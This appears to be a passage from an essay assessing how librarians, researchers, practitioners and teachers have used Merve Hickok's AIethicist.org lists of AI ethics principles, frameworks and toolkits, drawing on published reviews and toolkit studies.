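The best-documented recommendation comes from librarians. The Wisconsin guide, Ethical AI and Librarianship, has catalogue records for Hickok's principles and frameworks collections, both dated 13 June 2025. According to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Project Overview*, the guide is meant to help librarians decide how to bring AI into their services and help library users understand how AI may affect them. It is also for people who teach or study library science. Wan-Chen Lee, an assistant professor at the university, led the project with support from the American Library Association.

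Lee's team looked for free and open resources published between 2020 and 2024. They preferred resources that cover libraries, AI and ethics together, and included only a limited number that cover two of the three. Hickok's lists are about AI ethics in general, so they were presumably among the exceptions. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Resource Lists* page has her two collections alongside 16 other lists and channels, nearly all from libraries or organizations for information professionals. The team apparently thought librarians needed something from outside their field, and chose Hickok's collections.

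It is hard to tell how many librarians have followed the recommendation. The home page of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's guide, *Ethical AI and Librarianship*, still has the placeholder "X resources" instead of a number, so the guide may be unfinished.

Other recommendations are briefer. Bland suggests Hickok's books and podcasts page to readers who want to "go deeper", and Explore AI Ethics lists the whole site. The person who saved the frameworks page on Dropmark probably meant to use it, but may never have opened it again.

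Many other mentions of the site are in Hickok's biographies. For example, her biography in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) identifies her as the site's founder. These mentions make the site's name better known, but they aren't evidence that anyone found its lists useful.

### Where researchers found their documents

A list like Hickok's is an obvious place for researchers to look for AI ethics documents to review. Jobin and colleagues found some of their 84 documents through "linkhubs", web pages that gather links. These included the AI principles of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. But the researchers had finished their search by mid-2019, when AIethicist.org may not have existed.

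Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) could have used the site for *Worldwide AI Ethics*, their analysis of 200 documents from 37 countries, but nothing in their description of the method indicates that they did. Their primary sources were AlgorithmWatch's inventory and Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a repository with 90 documents. After removing duplicates, they searched the web for more, using phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Guidelines" and "Artificial Intelligence Framework". These searches could easily have led them to Hickok's pages, which have similar titles.

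Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping AI Ethics*, took all their candidate documents from existing repositories and earlier reviews. They started with 730 and discarded 53 that they could not access, 69 that were drafts or not in English, and 98 that did not address AI ethics. They then removed 74 that did not recommend how AI should be, which left 436. The largest repository they compared, run by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, includes 360 of these.

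Gornet and colleagues name seven online collections of AI documents and resources, but not AIethicist.org. Size does not explain the omission, since Hickok's frameworks page alone has 231 entries. The seven include a blog post by the roboticist Alan Winfield, which accounts for 24 documents in their comparison, and a GitHub page that accounts for 15.

A better explanation may be that Winfield sets out the principles in each document, which saves a reviewer work, while Hickok mostly provides a title and a link. The researchers would also have rejected many of her entries, because they excluded purely technical documents and her frameworks page has a lot of software. Her principles page would have suited them better, but they may not have known about it.

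Studies of toolkits show a similar pattern. In May and June 2021, Wong and colleagues looked for toolkits in the references of recent papers and searched Google as a practitioner might, with phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit". They found 57 candidates and kept 27. Some of the search results were lists of toolkits, and Hickok's site could have been one of them.

The 27 include the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit and pymetrics's auditing tool, both of which are also on Hickok's page. This overlap isn't evidence that the researchers used her list, because both tools are easy to find with a search engine, and two people who collect well-known toolkits separately will find many of the same ones.

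Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, reused Wong's 27 toolkits. They added 36 from the online collection of the Knowledge Center Data & Society, a Belgian organization, and two released in 2023. After removing two duplicates, they had 63 toolkits, and they credited none of them to Hickok.

The only clear case of a paper citing AIethicist.org as a source of documents is Hickok's own 2020 paper, though there may well be others. Citations probably understate how much people use any site of this kind, because a student who finds the OECD's principles through Hickok's list will normally cite the OECD rather than the list.

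### Whether it changed anyone's work

There is no known account of a person or organization acting differently because of AIethicist.org. The OECD invites people who have used a tool in its catalogue to describe their experience, but the entry for Hickok's teaching deck, the Trustworthy AI Cards, has no use cases.

This is only weak evidence that the cards have had no effect. Writing up a use case takes time and brings the writer little benefit. A company that found a flaw in its hiring software while using the cards would also have a good reason to keep quiet.

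Better evidence could be as simple as a city official reporting that she found Canada's impact assessment through Hickok's page, filled it in, and then asked the vendor for a right to suspend the software. Visitor numbers would be less useful, because a person can open a long page of links, feel overwhelmed, and leave.

### Whether practitioners use toolkits at all

Hickok's frameworks page can only help practitioners if they use what is on it. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) write in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* that studies show industry practitioners seldom use AI ethics toolkits. They give several reasons. Academics often develop toolkits without working with industry, so the toolkits don't fit practitioners' needs. Some are cumbersome and overload users with information. Many practitioners also don't know what is available, because they work in separate disciplines and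 the makers promote their toolkits badly.

Hollanek and colleagues give no figure for "seldom", and they cite two studies for it. In the first, as Wong and colleagues describe it, Richardson and colleagues (2021) gave machine learning practitioners simulated scenarios and observed them using toolkits. An experiment like this can show that a toolkit is confusing, but it is a poor way to find out how many people use toolkits in their jobs, because the exercise required participants to use them. The second, by Vakkuri and colleagues (2022), is a gap analysis of how software companies deal with AI ethics, which is closer to the question but covers more than toolkits.

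Hollanek's team also had a reason to find fault with existing toolkits, because they were presenting their own, HEAT, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses seven areas of concern instead of a checklist, and users revisit them throughout a project. The team developed HEAT with an industry partner to avoid the problems they describe, but left the results of user testing for later papers.

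Wong and colleagues seem to disagree, since they call toolkits "widely used" in a footnote. When choosing their sample, they looked for signs of use, such as a toolkit's search ranking or contributions to its code. One of them worked in industry and could add what he knew about teams there. They dropped only seven of their 57 candidates for low use, and two more for being mainly academic papers.

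Sadek and colleagues used similar signs and got a much bleaker result. They started with 63 toolkits, kept those for technical practitioners, and excluded those that regulatory bodies had made about regulation. Of the 21 left, only six showed evidence of recent use. Requiring recent use may explain part of the difference, because a toolkit that people discussed in 2021 could have lost its users by 2023. Both teams relied on public evidence, so they would have missed a company that uses a checklist only in its own meetings.

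These findings are compatible if a few well-known toolkits get most of the use and the rest get very little. In that case, Hickok would help practitioners more by marking which toolkits have active users than by adding another hundred links. Her list can make people aware of more toolkits, which addresses one of the problems Hollanek's team describes. But it can't fix a badly designed toolkit, and its length may add to the overload.

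There are also some obstacles that no list of resources can remove. Wong and colleagues cite Madaio and others (2020), who found that pressure to release products quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical concerns. An engineer under that pressure may know which toolkit she needs and still not use it before the deadline.

### Learners and teachers

Hickok also made AIethicist.org for beginners and academic researchers, so low use in industry is a less serious objection to the site than it may seem. A student can learn from a toolkit that no company has adopted, and even from a bad one if a teacher asks what is wrong with it.

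Sadek and colleagues offer some evidence that people can learn from toolkits. In spring 2023, they ran four two-and-a-half-hour online workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of whom were students. Participants matched cards from a Nokia toolkit to human values such as privacy, first alone and then as a group. They then brainstormed with the Nokia toolkit and a deck of cards from MIT. Sadek and colleagues concluded that worked examples and open-ended prompts helped participants understand the values and think about how to build them into AI systems.

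This was a small study of volunteers, and it did not observe them at work. Two of its four authors worked at Nokia Bell Labs, but the team removed the creators' names from the copy of the Nokia toolkit that participants saw.

The findings support Hickok's cards more than her lists, because the cards have the examples and questions that helped in the workshops, which the lists mostly lack. Sadek and colleagues also point out that nobody had yet studied how a toolkit's physical or digital form affects its users, so it is unknown whether a printed deck has any advantage over the same questions on a screen.

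The bare lists become more useful with a teacher. Suppose a lecturer in library science asks her students to pick three documents from the principles collection, one each from an international body, a government and a company. They have to work out what transparency means in each document and whether a library could check that a chatbot vendor had complied. One student might find a promise of openness that would be almost impossible to check, while another might find a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine, which a librarian could check in a minute. Hickok's page would save the lecturer an afternoon of searching, but she would have to write the questions herself.
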